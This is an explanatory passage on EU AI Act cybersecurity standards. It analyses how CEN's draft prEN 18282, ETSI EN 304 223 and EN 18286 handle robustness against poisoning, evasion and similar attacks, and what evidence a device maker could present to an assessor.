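CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) is the draft standard meant to support Article 15(5). It went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. According to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a security goal.

These could be measured thresholds, test procedures that every laboratory must follow, or rules for how a provider documents its reasoning. The draft's structure is a good indication of which. The provider first describes the system's circumstances, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, determines the risks and decides which to accept. Next it selects measures against each attack named in Article 15(5), under headings taken from the law's own verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Another section covers threats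 to generative AI, including language models. Testing and documentation come last.

The draft is unlikely to set thresholds. In the edition from DIN, the German standards institute, the measures take up about eleven pages and the testing requirements about four. The "Acceptance criteria" section shares one page with parts of the testing and documentation rules, which leaves almost no room for separate limits for poisoning, evasion and theft in products as different as a pump and a recruitment tool. The draft also has no normative references (other standards that a user must follow), so it doesn't import limits or attack methods from elsewhere.

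The draft standard defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. It doesn't specify how to measure the perturbation or set a limit on its size, so two laboratories could disagree about whether a given picture qualifies. On its own, the definition also excludes large changes, such as the addition of harmless code that can help a malicious app evade a detector. The separate definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

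The draft contains parts of a test procedure. Its headings on adversarial testing cover the choice of relevant attacks, the design and execution of tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. This is useful, but the draft devotes only about one page to adversarial testing. FIDO's rules, by comparison, prescribe exact numbers of people, fakes and presentations. The draft's general requirements can make providers run a test, but two laboratories could meet them with different tests.

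The draft standard appears to rely mostly on documented reasoning. According to its introduction, techniques for AI security are not equally mature for all systems. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure but must justify the choice in the technical documentation. The introduction also states that nobody can eliminate all risks and that the standard does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

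The criteria are therefore probably objective in the way that an audit is. Two assessors should agree on whether the provider considered data poisoning, tested for it and recorded the result. They may still disagree on whether the tests were strong enough or the remaining risk was acceptable. The draft defines risk partly by the probability of an incident, which is particularly hard to estimate for attacks. An attack success rate measures how likely an attempt is to work, but the probability of an incident also depends on how likely someone is to try.

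The draft can still change. In Lithuania, the public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's project record on the website of the national standards body. Next, the enquiry closes and CEN's members hold a formal vote. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Until the standard is cited there, following prEN 18282 gives a provider no presumption of compliance.

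Outsiders can see little of this process. Tamponi and colleagues complain that copyright restricts access even to finished standards. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness is especially important when a standard relies on judgement, because researchers who specialise in breaking defences could point out which criteria a weak defence would meet.

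### ETSI's baseline for AI security

Europe already has a finished standard on the same subject. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes ETSI EN 304 223, which applies to systems based on deep neural networks, including generative AI. The standard has 13 principles covering design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The threats it addresses include data poisoning and prompt injection.

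The standard grew out of a British code of practice and guidelines from the UK and US cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The British code requires developers to test their models and systems before release and recommends independent testers. It doesn't set a score that models must reach.

EN 304 223 and prEN 18282 differ mainly in their legal role. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC. EN 304 223 is a general baseline that vendors, integrators and operators can adopt voluntarily, and complying with it does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 15. It is also wider in one respect, because it covers neural networks whether or not the law classifies their use as high-risk. The CEN draft is intended for high-risk systems, although it can also apply to others.

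ETSI's companion specification for conformity assessment, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026. Such a document can make an audit more repeatable by stating what evidence satisfies each requirement. For example, if a principle calls for a record of where training data came from, two assessors can look for the same record. To make attack tests equally repeatable, TS 104 216 would have to specify which attacks to run, how much effort to put into them and what result counts as a pass.

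### Later deadlines and the first cited standard

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include the late arrival of standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates apply whether or not standards have been published, and warns companies not to count on another extension. If prEN 18282 is late again, providers will have to comply with Article 15 without it.

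Some products will be exempt from the duties for longer. A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. The Digital Omnibus doesn't explain whether retraining counts as such a change. Whether it does will determine how many existing systems are ever tested, because new weights can completely change a model's robustness while its architecture and purpose stay the same.

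One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole procedure. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls its work. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite of standards and not specific to any sector.

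The *Horizon Scanner* (2026) of the Irish law firm Arthur Cox confirms that EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard cited for the AI Act. Providers that meet the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17, on quality management, but not with Article 15. A provider can therefore follow excellent procedures and still sell a model that fails under a simple attack.

EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to entry into force as a harmonised standard. At the same pace, CEN would have to adopt the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, by the beginning of September 2027 for it to be ready when the first duties apply. Providers would need it considerably earlier to design products around it.

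### What a provider could show an assessor today

Suppose that the maker of the AI-controlled infusion pump wants to prepare for its assessment now. It could assemble several kinds of evidence:

- **Quality management:** an audit against EN 18286 shows that the company has procedures for risk, testing and changes. This is the only item on the list with a presumption of conformity behind it, and that presumption is for Article 17.
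- **A threat model:** the maker lists who might attack the pump and which readings they could change. An attacker near the patient might alter a sensor's signal but have no access to the stored weights.
- **A proof for the network:** if the network has only a few inputs, as in the aircraft system ACAS Xu, a verifier may be able to prove that no permitted change of the readings produces a dangerous dose. The maker still has to justify the permitted range.
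- **Attack results:** where a proof is out of reach, the maker can report the attacks it tried, including adaptive ones, with the exact version of the model and the altered inputs. The assessor can replay the successes and commission a stronger attack.
- **Training records:** the sources of the data, the code and the random seeds let an assessor repeat parts of the training and look for poisoning.
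- **Safeguards:** a laboratory can test the dose limiter directly and check that an alarm goes off when sensors disagree.
- **Ordinary security:** penetration tests can show whether an intruder is able to replace the software or steal the weights.

The maker could organise this evidence according to prEN 18282, though the final version may differ, or use EN 304 223 as a checklist. A notified body can verify every item, and a second body would probably agree on most of the facts.

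Two assessors might disagree about whether the same test results are acceptable. If the attacks caused a dangerously low dose in 2% of attempts and an alarm caught half of those, one assessor could call the remaining 1% appropriate for a supervised hospital ward, while another could call it unacceptable for any pump. Article 15 doesn't set a threshold, so the maker would have to defend its own in the technical documentation.
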